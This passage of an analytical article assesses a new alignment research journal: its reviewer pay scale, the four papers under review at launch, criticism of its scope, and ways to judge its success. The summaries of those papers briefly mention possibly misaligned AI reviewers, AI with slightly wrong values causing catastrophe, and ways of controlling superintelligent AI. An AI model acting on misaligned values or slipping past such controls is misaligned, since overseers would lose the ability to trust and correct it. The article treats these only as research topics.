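Both reviewers would earn three times what ODYSSEY offered. Two standard reviews and one excellent one would cost $2,700, close to the $3,000 a paper that the founders consider reasonable. They say a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on review would add 1.5% to 6%. At 20 papers a year, the reviewers would cost about $60,000, and somewhat more counting reviews of rejected papers.

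The scale pays more for excellence than for speed on papers longer than ten pages, and less on shorter ones. Finishing three weeks early adds $300, while excellence adds $500 on a 20-page paper and $200 on a five-page one. A more serious flaw is that the speed bonus depends on when the first report arrives, and ODYSSEY's first reports were already prompt. The delays came later, in the replies to authors, for which the scale pays nothing extra. The founders noticed the slow replies and suggested that payment might have to cover the whole conversation.

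The editor would decide which reviews are excellent and could be tempted to favour friends. Reviewers may also come to believe that a positive report pays better. Some of the best reviewers can't accept payment, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute and many foreign students in the United States. The founders would let them direct the money to a charity, but concede that this is a much weaker incentive. Trials elsewhere found that payment mostly made reviewers faster, so the new evidence for other journals would come from doubling the pay for excellent reviews.

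### The first weeks

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open to everyone. In the spring, the founders had hoped to receive the first submissions as early as April, and eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. They started later, with invited papers.

After submissions opened, the Alignment Journal's homepage listed four papers under review and no published ones. Three are mathematical. One is about when a panel of possibly misaligned AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions. Another is about when an AI that learned slightly wrong values would cause a catastrophe, and a third proves that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its surroundings, even if it acts partly at random. The fourth paper reviews proposed ways of controlling superintelligent AI, focusing on their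 limitations, and is the type of paper that arXiv's rule affects.

The four papers suit the scope well, but some of the mathematical ones might have got into a machine-learning conference. The page also showed that the editors had filled three of the nine reviewer places. Two papers had neither of the two reviewers they needed, one had one of two, and the last had two of three. Some of these papers may have gone up only days before. Even so, a public list with an invitation to volunteer had not filled the places by itself, and the editors will have to do much of the recruiting.

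The journal has not yet finished handling any papers, so its turnaround time is unknown, and it has not disclosed how many submissions it has received since opening. Most of the public criticism dates from before the launch. One commenter objected to the name because much of the theory in scope is about AI safety in general rather than giving AI systems the right values. Others said that the first announcement used so much of LessWrong's vocabulary, such as "counterfactually positive impact", that ordinary academics would assume the journal was not for them. The founders agreed to write more conventionally.

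The hardest criticism for the founders to answer came from someone who thinks the main open questions in alignment are philosophical, and who asked whether the journal would publish speculative philosophy. The founders replied that publishing work with less objective standards is risky for a new technical journal, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it. They are probably right, but speculative conceptual work is what conferences are least able to judge, so the journal may win outsiders' respect by turning away some of the authors who most lack a venue.

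### Signs of success and failure

The founders have promised to publish the journal's turnaround times, reviewer load and author satisfaction. They say they will continue only if the community responds well and the editorial board still thinks the journal does something other venues would not. These commitments are useful, though authors whose papers the journal accepted will tend to be satisfied with it.

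Speed will be the easiest result to judge. The fastest conferences take about three months, so a typical decision within two months would be an improvement. Taking eight months, as ILIAD did, would remove much of the reason for paying reviewers. The figures should include rejected papers and the time authors spend on revisions. An average over accepted papers alone could look good even if difficult ones waited half a year for a decision.

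Ryan's threshold of 20 great papers a year is a fair target for the journal's second or third year. If it publishes only five or six, as the AGI journal does in many years, either the demand was never there or authors prefer to wait for a conference. Publishing 20 papers that NeurIPS would have accepted would also be a kind of failure, since the journal would only have moved them to a place where fewer people look. The editors could check for this by asking authors at submission where else they had sent the paper, and by tracking what happens to the papers they reject.

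Who reviews for the journal and who cites it would show whether it is isolated. The founders want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, so they could publish the share of reviews written by people with no previous connection to ILIAD or the Alignment Forum. If nearly all reviewers and authors already knew each other after two years, the journal would be doing much the same job as the private Google Docs at greater expense. With only 20 papers, any such percentage has a margin of error of up to about 22 percentage points, so small year-to-year changes will not be meaningful.

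Prestige will take longest to build. An early sign of it would be researchers sending the journal their best work when they could publish it elsewhere, and a later sign would be universities counting its papers when they hire. Neither is likely before about 2030, and by then the founders will have had to raise the equivalent of their first year's funding several more times. *Distill*'s editors burned out even though they had good articles and many readers, so this journal's editors could also do well on every other measure and still stop. The journal's editors have promised that accepted papers will stay online if that happens.
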